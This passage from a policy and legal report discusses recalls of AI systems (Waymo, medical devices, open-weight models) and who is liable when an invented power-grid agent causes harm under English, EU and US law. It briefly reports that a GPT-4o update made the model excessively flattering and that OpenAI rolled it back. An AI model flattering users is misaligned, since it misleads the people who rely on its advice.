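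The freeway recalls are stronger evidence that a remedy failed. In the spring of 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it investigated the causes of problems around construction zones. NHTSA (2026) records that the company began updating its software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California banned the company from its freeways, calling the repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

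If a company with full control of a few thousand cars can have to repair nearly the same fault twice, a vendor whose agent works in 200 different utilities should expect its first repair to miss some cases. The vendor could run the repaired agent without write access for a while and compare its proposals with the engineers' decisions.

### AI medical devices

Medicine also has a long history of recalls, and researchers have begun to count those involving AI. For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. Nearly all the devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a manufacturer to test a device on patients first.

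Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled. The study counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one recall event, for a total of 182. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these, and delayed or lost functions caused 44. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 of the events (59.3%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. "Unresolved" means that the FDA has not formally closed the recall, so some of these devices may already have been repaired.

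Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Both figures are adjusted for the other factor, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. A study of this kind cannot establish that a lack of validation caused the recalls. Public companies may also sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

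A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), weakens the finding about validation. Of the 903 devices it followed, manufacturers recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 39% higher, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

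A low recall rate does not prove that a product is safe. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and a vendor of agents could likewise use routine updates, which no regulator counts, to fix dangerous faults.

### The rollback and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the nearest thing to a recall of a widely used hosted model. The update, released on 25 April, made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that its tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

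OpenAI could roll back ChatGPT for its hundreds of millions of users without any of them having to install anything. It was weaker at finding the defect, because its tests had not measured flattery. The rollback could not retract advice the faulty version had already given, and OpenAI had no practical way to find everyone who had acted on it.

Removing the model altogether proved harder than rolling it back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, many of them describing an emotional attachment to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be several hundred thousand people. Users petitioned against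 the decision, without success. The recall was still incomplete, because software developers could reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

The retirement was a product decision, not an official safety measure, but a regulator should expect similar resistance. Businesses would have more practical complaints, such as having to repeat their tests on the replacement model at short notice.

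### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

On 15 April 2024, a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models. The team took the files down about a day later because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the files and soon put them back online, and the team could not recall those copies.

People can download an open-weight model without giving a name, pass it on and run it offline. A website that hosts models can recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, but retraining or compressing the model changes the fingerprint. Licences are little help in a recall because common ones, such as Apache 2.0, grant permission permanently. Even if the developer could revoke a licence, doing so would only let the developer sue the holders it could identify.

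Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy and each independently deletes it with probability 0.99 when asked:

expected copies left = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

P(no copies left) = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A recall that removed 99% of the faulty copies would be excellent for an ordinary defect, but it would almost certainly fail for a model that could help somebody attack a power grid. The people most likely to keep a copy are those who want to misuse it, and they can make more copies from one.

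A recall of open-weight models can therefore reach only organisations that want to comply or that a regulator can identify. These include most infrastructure operators. Cloud companies can stop serving the model, hosting sites can remove it, and a water regulator can order utilities to replace it. Aldmoor could comply if its register recorded which agents ran on the model or on a version that a vendor had retrained and renamed.

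### Recall powers in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to deployers. A withdrawal aims to stop a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a hosted agent for every customer would therefore count as a recall, even though nothing goes back to the provider. The definition of a recall does not include reversing what the system has already done.

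Article 20 puts the first duty on the provider of a high-risk system. A provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities. These duties will start to apply at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

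Article 79 covers providers that do not act on their own. A national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents such a risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach, it must require the operator (which here includes the provider) to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period it sets, of at most 15 working days. If the operator does not take adequate action, the authority can restrict or recall the system in its own country and must notify the European Commission and other member states, which can object. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

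The postponement of the high-risk rules did not cover these enforcement articles, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Until December 2027, however, the Act sets few requirements that an infrastructure agent could breach.

For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments binding. If a developer ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this enforcement power since August 2026. The Act defines recall only for systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model would involve if its developer had already published the files. The developer might only be able to take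 them down.

Neither national authorities nor the Commission appears to have used these powers to recall an AI system or model so far, which is unsurprising after four months. Nobody has therefore tested whether 15 working days is long enough to replace an agent that runs part of a water network.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, may also cover agent software on an operator's own machines. It lets authorities order the withdrawal or recall of products with significant security risks. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027.

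### Recall powers in the United States

No federal statute gives a US agency a general power to recall an AI model. Several agencies can act within their own fields.

| Agency | What it can order | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A manufacturer must notify owners and repair a safety defect free of charge | Vehicles and their equipment |
| FDA | A manufacturer must stop distributing a device and, after a chance for a hearing, recall it | Medical devices that will probably cause serious harm or death |
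| Consumer Product Safety Commission | A company must stop sales and repair, replace or refund a product | Consumer products; the law is unclear on software sold by itself |
| CISA, the cyber security agency | Federal civilian agencies must patch or disconnect a product | No such power over private utilities |
| Commerce Department | Companies must stop certain dealings in technology linked to foreign adversaries | National-security risks |

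The Commerce Department's best-known order against software was closer to a withdrawal than a recall. In June 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program in the United States and, from late September, from updating copies already installed there. Customers could legally keep using the program, though it became less safe as it went out of date.

Agencies rarely need to order a recall. Waymo called its school-bus recall voluntary, which in this field means only that NHTSA did not order it. Once a carmaker determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, the law requires it to repair the defect and to report it within five working days. A developer that rolls back a chatbot or coding agent usually has no such duty and could have left the faulty version in service.

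Restricting a permit can be faster than ordering a recall. California kept Waymo off its freeways by limiting the company's operations in the state, without first having to settle how the software should be repaired. State regulators of water and electricity could similarly order utilities to stop using a particular agent, if their powers over safety and service are broad enough. Such an order would work equally well for hosted and open-weight models because it applies to the utility running the agent.

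Legislative proposals have focused on release and shutdown. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. Lawmakers limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control after objections that nobody could meet it for open-weight models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Under such a law, a company could lose permission to offer its model, but the bill would not create the notices, lists of copies and checks on the remedy that make up a vehicle recall.

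### When a recall cuts off a service people need

Medical regulators have long dealt with recalls of products that patients depend on. When Philips recalled millions of breathing machines in June 2021 because their foam could break down, it told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop treatment before speaking to a doctor, since stopping was more dangerous for some of them than using the recalled machine.

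Recalling an agent can present many services with the same choice at once, because almost all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on the same three developers. If one of these developers had to withdraw a model overnight, hospitals, utilities and banks would all need their fallbacks in the same week, and many might call the same contractors.

Suppose the defect in Aldmoor's agent causes a serious pressure failure about once in 10,000 nights at each of the 200 utilities. If the vendor switches the agent off, 190 utilities can return to simple automatic controls with almost no risk. The other ten have let those controls decay and no longer have enough trained staff, so without the agent each would have a serious failure about once in 500 nights.

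| Decision | Expected serious failures in 1,000 nights |
|---|---|
| Leave the agent running at all 200 utilities | 20 |
| Switch it off at all 200 | 20 |
| Switch it off at the 190 with a working fallback | 1 |

The best order therefore treats utilities differently. The ten could keep the agent for a limited time while the regulator sends staff to restore the old controls. During that time, the minimum pressure would be higher, and an engineer would telephone the repair crews before each change. Waymo's restrictions on driving on freeways and in bad weather similarly remove the most dangerous use and keep the rest of the service running.

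This calculation assumes that failures at different utilities are independent. If the defect lets an attacker take control of the agents, all ten could fail on the same night, and a short planned interruption may be better than leaving the agents connected. In either case, the vendor and the regulator need to know which utilities can manage without the agent. They are unlikely to find out in time unless the utilities have already tested their fallbacks and reported the results.

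## Who is liable to the people harmed

Repairing or recalling an agent does not compensate the people it has already hurt. Unless somebody offers to pay, they have to work out which of the companies behind the agent to sue and what they must prove. A negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability does not. Most claims about agents still depend on negligence, but the European Union will apply a form of strict liability to new software from 9 December 2026.

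In an invented case, Denholt Power runs the cables and transformers that bring electricity to an English town, and uses an agent to protect them from overloading. One January evening, the agent reads a three-hour-old transformer temperature, calculates that the transformer is about to fail and disconnects the district it supplies. Nobody has to approve the action. Crews need nine hours to restore power.

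A patient on a home ventilator suffers a brain injury after the battery runs out. A household loses £400 of frozen food. A metalworks loses £40,000 of metal that solidifies in its furnace, the £15,000 profit it would have made on that metal, and £200,000 of profit on later batches it could not make without electricity. Assume none of them has a contract with Denholt, with the agent's vendor or with the model developer.

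### What a negligence claim has to prove

In England, the patient has to prove that Denholt owed a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of a reasonable company in its position, that this caused the injury, and that an injury of this kind was foreseeable. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) sets out how courts would probably apply such tests to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published this legal statement in July 2026. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on the statement, it covers unintended harm but not public authorities' use of AI.

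Denholt probably owed the patient a duty of care. English courts impose a duty more readily on a party that causes harm by acting than on one that fails to prevent it, and the agent cut off a working supply. Denholt would also find it hard to argue that too few people depend on a ventilator at home for it to have considered them. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), the House of Lords held an electricity board liable to a blind man who tripped over the guard around its trench, because blind pedestrians were common enough for the board to expect them. British electricity distributors also keep registers of medically dependent customers.

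Whether companies further up the chain owe a duty depends on how specific their product is. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the application was likely to make harmful errors that users would struggle to detect. The vendor of an agent for power grids fits this description well. The developer of a general-purpose model would probably owe no duty for uses it could not foresee.

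Whether Denholt was careless depends on what it could have done instead. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose:

careless if *B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of that harm. English judges weigh the same factors without the formula. Suppose that for £20,000 a year Denholt could have made the agent take a fresh reading and check the register before every disconnection. If omitting these checks creates a 1% chance each year of a £4 million injury, the expected harm is £40,000 a year, twice the cost of the checks, and Denholt was careless to omit them. The claim is weaker if the agent's behaviour was harder to foresee. If nobody could have known that the agent might act on old readings, *P* would have looked close to zero, and no precaution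 would have seemed worth its cost.

Denholt's best defence may concern causation. Under the usual "but for" test, the patient has to show that the injury would not have happened without Denholt's carelessness. Denholt could reply that the transformer was overloaded and would have failed within the hour, leaving the district without power for even longer. The sensor's later readings will probably settle this if Denholt has kept them. If Denholt has not kept them, A&O Shearman explains, a court can draw inferences in the patient's favour because Denholt helped create the uncertainty. Experts can also run simulations with different inputs or safeguards.

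Several careless acts sometimes combine to cause an injury, even though none of them was necessary or sufficient on its own. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that, according to the Taskforce's final statement, a victim of AI could in principle succeed in such a case by proving that one party "materially contributed" to the damage. Courts already accept this in some industrial disease and clinical negligence claims.

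The patient does not have to show that Denholt could have predicted the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), where a paraffin lamp exploded and burned a boy, the House of Lords required only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. An operator can therefore be liable if an unjustified power cut was an obvious risk, even if nobody expected the way the agent came to cut the power. This leaves a smaller responsibility gap than Matthias feared, because few operators that let an agent disconnect customers could call a wrong disconnection unforeseeable.

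For the household, the expense of a claim is a bigger obstacle than the law. Spoiled food is damaged property, but an expert report on the agent could cost many times £400, and the winner of a small claim in England generally cannot recover most legal costs.

English law compensates only part of the metalworks' loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the cable to a factory, leaving it without power for 14½ hours. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory the damage to the metal in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the lost profit on four further melts that the power cut prevented. The judges feared that a single power cut could otherwise lead to an unlimited number of claims for lost business. On the same reasoning, the metalworks could recover £55,000 and would have to bear the other £200,000, however careless Denholt had been.

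New York adopted a harsher rule after the 1977 blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), its highest court rejected a 77-year-old tenant's claim against the power company for a fall on dark stairs in his building. The company had been grossly negligent, but its customer for the stair lighting was the landlord. Under that rule, a patient who lives with a relative might have no claim if the relative pays the electricity bill.

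### Staff, agents and duties that stay with the operator

The patient would have an easier claim if a human controller at Denholt had carelessly relied on the old reading. An employer is vicariously liable for harm that its staff negligently cause in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. AI has no legal personality in English law, so an agent cannot commit a legal wrong for which someone else could be liable. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce therefore concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool.

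When an agent makes the mistake, the patient has to show that a person or company behind it was careless, for instance in choosing the agent, limiting its actions or supervising it. If nobody was careless, Denholt pays nothing, though it would have owed millions had a controller made the same mistake. An operator could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with an agent that is no safer. This is probably the most serious gap in the English rules, and it will matter more as agents take over more of the work.

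Denholt would still answer for the people who work with the agent. If an engineer had carelessly switched off the check on old readings to stop it interrupting other jobs, Denholt would be vicariously liable for that.

An organisation also keeps some duties even when someone else does the work. These "non-delegable" duties include a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes how the Taskforce's final statement expanded on this kind of duty. A National Health Service trust that uses a company's diagnostic tool could be liable for harm from a fault in it, even if the trust took all reasonable steps. The trust could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

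Denholt would similarly owe its own engineers a safe system of work, so it would probably have to pay if the agent switched a cable back on while one of them was repairing it. The patient at home has a weaker claim. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson, the Supreme Court linked non-delegable duties to an existing relationship in which the defendant has a vulnerable person in its custody or care. Delivering power to the patient's street does not put the patient in Denholt's custody or care.

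### Whether existing English law is enough

The Taskforce believes that English courts can deal with AI as they have with earlier technologies, by extending existing rules case by case. Mishcon de Reya quotes the Taskforce as seeing "no conceptual reason" why negligence should not apply. The Denholt case partly supports this, since a judge could decide all three claims using decades-old rules. Critics are more worried about whether the victims would ever get before a judge.

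APIL, which represents personal injury lawyers in England, argues in its 2026 response to the draft *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* that uncertainty about causation will make these cases so risky for any law firm that victims may be unable to find a lawyer. An injured person may have the damaged product but no access to the software that ran it, particularly before a lawsuit begins. The manufacturer may blame a component from a company abroad. APIL also warns of a "justice gap" if courts decide that behaviour an AI system learned for itself breaks the chain of causation between the developer's choices and the harm.

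APIL's members earn their living from such claims, but the Law Society, which represents solicitors generally, has a similar concern. *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* reports that the Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, wants it to be "easier to legally prove what caused AI harm". The passage on material contribution, which the Taskforce added after the consultation, may help a victim at trial, but it does little to help a lawyer who has to decide, before seeing any logs, whether to take the case.

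Summaries of the statement also differ on highly autonomous systems. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people. A&O Shearman reports that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at high levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both can be right, because when nobody supervises each step, there are fewer people other than the developer to blame, but the agent's actions are harder to foresee.

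The Taskforce also suggests, to the firm's surprise, that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has previously sent out updates to deal with risks. A vendor might then prefer not to repair its product. The firm thinks the fear of liability for leaving a known fault in place is probably a stronger incentive, which seems right for a vendor whose customers run power grids.

In this case, Britain's strict liability law is weaker than its negligence law. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but Whittaker explains that it currently covers AI only inside a physical product. The patient could therefore use the Act if the agent came built into a circuit-breaker controller, but probably not if the vendor supplied the same agent over the internet.

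The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission, an independent body that advises Parliament on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* page provisionally proposes that the law should treat software and AI systems as products however companies deliver them, compensate people for destroyed data, and let courts presume a defect when a claimant faces exceptional difficulties with evidence. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. For several years, most victims of a purely digital agent in England will therefore have to prove negligence.

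### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. If Denholt operated in an EU country and bought a new agent after that date, the patient could sue the agent's vendor as its manufacturer without proving that the vendor was careless. The model developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model made the agent defective.

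Denholt is not a manufacturer if it only uses the agent, so a claim against it would still depend on national law. As under the AI Act, its status changes if it builds its own agent or substantially modifies someone else's outside the vendor's control.

Electricity is also a product, but the patient was harmed by a power cut. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator strictly liable under the older rules for a surge that damaged household appliances. The operator had changed the voltage before the electricity reached customers, so the court treated the operator as the producer of defective electricity. A complete power cut is much harder to describe as defective electricity, so the patient would do better to argue that the agent was defective.

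#### Defects and updates

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the effect of other connected products and the product's ability to keep learning. A power-grid agent that disconnects homes because of a three-hour-old reading would probably fail this test, however carefully its vendor built it.

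Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Software manufacturers cannot use this defence if the product is still under their control and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A vendor that hosts an agent and changes it every week is therefore responsible for what those changes do, and for failing to fix a dangerous version.

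The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which can include open-weight models. A vendor that sells an agent built on such a model is still liable for the whole agent. But if Denholt had downloaded a hobbyist's model and built its own agent on it, Denholt might be the only manufacturer the people harmed could sue.

A manufacturer can also use the development-risk defence, which requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for agents, because a vendor may argue that no existing test would have revealed the failure. The argument would be weak for the old temperature reading, which a simple test could have covered, but stronger for a model that behaves well in a million tests and then does something bizarre. When the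 defence succeeds, strict liability comes close to negligence again.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each step easier. Once the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

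The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but, because of the case's complexity, still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure. DataGuidance notes that, under recital 48 of the directive, claimants do not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish such difficulties. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

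The directive obliges the defendant to disclose only evidence at its own disposal, a limit that matters particularly for agents. If the patient sues only the vendor, Denholt may hold the most useful records, including the breaker's log and the temperature the agent received. The patient would then have to obtain them through national procedure or sue Denholt in negligence as well.

#### Time limits and excluded losses

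A victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In most cases the right to compensation ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product, but a small update does not.

The same distinction could delay the new rules. The 1985 directive still governs products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. As with the AI Act's exemption for older systems, a vendor could argue that weekly updates to an agent it first supplied in 2025 are too small to bring it under the new rules. The old rules also make victims bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so the household would recover nothing.

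Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The metalworks therefore cannot claim under it. The directive would cover a laptop that somebody uses both for work and at home.

| Victim | English negligence, against Denholt | New EU rules, against the agent's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Compensation for the injury, if Denholt was careless and this caused it | Compensation for the injury, if the agent was defective; court may presume defect or causation |
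| Household | £400, but the evidence may cost more than that | Full value of the food; another body may sue for many victims together |
| Metalworks | At most £55,000 of its £255,000 loss | Nothing |

Vendors cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive. They also cannot owe less because Denholt, or anyone else other than the victim, was partly to blame. If the vendor and the model developer are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves.

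### Uneven adoption across Europe

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

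Germany has since adopted its new act, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, Januschewsky reports. Austria closed its consultation on a draft only on 12 November, and as of 4 December parliament's website still listed no government bill. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the United Kingdom does not have to.

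If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private vendor. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but neither is as good as a clear right against the vendor.

National laws will also differ, even though the directive is meant to set one standard. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. If an agent failed in a way nobody could have discovered, its vendor could therefore be liable in Finland but have a defence in Germany. Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, and it is unclear whether courts will find that wording compatible with the directive.

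### California's AB 316 and the federal bills

California has taken a much smaller step. Its Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In a California court, Denholt, the vendor and the model developer could not escape liability by saying that the agent had decided by itself to cut the power.

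The law does not create a new right to compensation or make anyone strictly liable. The patient would still have to prove duty, carelessness and causation, or use California's existing product liability rules. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Denholt could argue, for example, that no reasonable operator would have expected the agent to act on old readings. That may sound much like saying the agent acted on its own, but Denholt would have to explain what it knew and tested, and could not use the agent's independence alone as an excuse.

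Arguments about who else was at fault can also reduce what a victim receives. In California negligence cases, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury puts 60% of the blame on a vendor that has gone bankrupt, the victim loses 60% of those damages.

Two bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. An operator that substantially modified or intentionally misused the system could be liable like a developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when licensed professionals use their AI, if the developers publish certain technical information. Neither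 bill appears to have become law, and the 3 January deadline applies to them too.

Federal law could also override state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to prepare a legislative proposal that would override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Whether such a law would override AB 316 would depend on its wording, because AB 316 changes a defence in ordinary lawsuits and does not regulate how companies build AI.

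### What courts have decided so far

Very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, as Whittaker notes, and the most relevant ones concern cars, chatbots and hiring software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had looked down for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

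The jury blamed both Tesla and the driver, so vendors that rely on a person's duty to supervise may still be liable. The case depended partly on data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find but the victims' expert recovered. Few people harmed by an agent running on a company's own servers could hire an expert to recover such data.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its messages. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective. But future claimants in the United States can still cite the ruling to argue that software can be a product. An agent that opens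 a circuit breaker also raises fewer free-speech questions than a chatbot does.

A company that supplies AI may also be liable because its customers have handed it part of their work. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which supplies hiring software, directly for discrimination. Employers had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to the software, which could make Workday their legal agent. The ruling depended on the wording of discrimination laws, so it would not automatically help Denholt's victims. They could still make a similar argument against a vendor that runs part of a power network.

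The best recent guide to liability for power cuts is litigation that did not involve AI. Thousands of people sued Texas electricity companies over cuts that lasted for days during the winter storm of February 2021. In June 2025, the state's Supreme Court decided that the companies had not intentionally created a nuisance, but it gave the claimants a chance to restate their claim of gross negligence. The claimants are still arguing about the right legal claim more than four years after the storm, so people harmed by an agent should not expect a quick answer.

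### The case for strict liability

The European directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, but not operators. Some lawyers and politicians want to extend strict liability to operators. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for this for anyone who operates a high-risk AI system. In 2022 the European Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive that would only have made negligence easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement.

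The most obvious argument for strict liability is that victims cannot inspect the operator's systems. Denholt chose the agent, benefits from it and holds the records, whereas the patient knows only that the lights went out. Strict liability would also close the gap in liability that opens when an agent replaces an employee.

The economist Steven Shavell gave another reason for strict liability in 1980. Under negligence, a company pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, so it can ignore any other harm when deciding how much to use a dangerous technology. Suppose Denholt's agent saves it £300,000 a year but causes £500,000 of harm a year even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, Denholt pays for none of that harm and keeps the agent, even though the harm exceeds the savings by £200,000. Under strict liability, Denholt would switch the agent off because it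 would have to pay the full £500,000.

Strict liability can also discourage a switch to a safer system. Suppose human controllers cause four serious injuries a year, one of them through carelessness, and an agent would cause two. If each injury costs £1 million and Denholt is liable only for the careless one, it pays £1 million a year. If strict liability applied only to agents, Denholt would pay £2 million after switching, even though the number of injuries had halved. The law could avoid this by making the distributor strictly liable for every wrongful disconnection, whether a person or an agent carried it out. Denholt's bill would then fall from £4 million to £2 million when it switched.

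A rule about wrongful disconnections would also be easier to apply than one about "AI", because nobody would have to argue over whether a program was autonomous enough to be covered. The rule would have to exclude disconnections that protect the grid from a wider collapse. It might also cover only injury and property damage, not lost income, since a single outage can close thousands of businesses.

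Some laws require a party that victims can easily identify to pay first. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a listed self-driving car pays the victim of an accident and can then pursue whoever was responsible. APIL complained in February that the government had not listed any vehicles, so the Act has not helped anyone so far. German rules for household electricity connections instead presume that the network operator was at fault when a power cut causes damage, unless the operator proves otherwise. That presumption alone would solve much of the evidence problem for Denholt's victims, without making Denholt pay for accidents that no care could have prevented.

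### Whether an agent could be the defendant

A more radical idea is to let victims sue the agent itself. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and owe damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. A Law Commission discussion paper has since raised the idea for some AI systems, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*.

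Supporters of legal personality for agents see it as a way to compensate victims when nobody was at fault. If an agent had its own money, a court could order payment from that money without deciding whether the operator, vendor or model developer had made a mistake. The law could also make the agent the only defendant, so victims would not have to untangle the contracts between those companies.

An agent has no money unless somebody gives it some. If Denholt put £100,000 into its agent's account and the law let victims sue only the agent, a patient with a £4 million claim would be left £3.9 million short, and Denholt would have limited its liability for its own decisions to £100,000. If victims could also sue Denholt, they would gain only the extra fund, which a law could require without declaring the agent a person.

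Punishing an agent would also do little, since it has no career to lose. If a court emptied the agent's account, the model might not behave any differently, and the operator could start a new copy the next day. It is also unclear whether the legal person would be the model, one running copy of it, or the model together with its instructions and memory. If an agent changes models every few months, who the victim can sue would depend on which of these definitions the law uses.

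In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea. A year later, specialists advising the Commission concluded that legal personality was unnecessary because existing persons could bear the responsibility. The American states of Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed laws that deny personhood to AI.

Air Canada made a version of the argument in a small case in British Columbia, suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the airline's argument, held it responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812.

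## Dividing the loss by contract and insurance

If a court orders Denholt Power to compensate the ventilator patient, another company may still end up bearing the cost. Denholt can try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, the vendor can turn to the model developer, and each of them can turn to an insurer. How much they recover depends mostly on the contracts and insurance policies they signed long before the accident.

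Cloud companies dealt with a simpler version of this problem by telling customers that the supplier secures the servers and the customer secures whatever it puts on them. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that this division is not enough for agents and calls for a shared model that settles, among other things, who pays when something goes wrong. Suppliers' standard terms already settle much of the question of who pays, usually in the supplier's favour.
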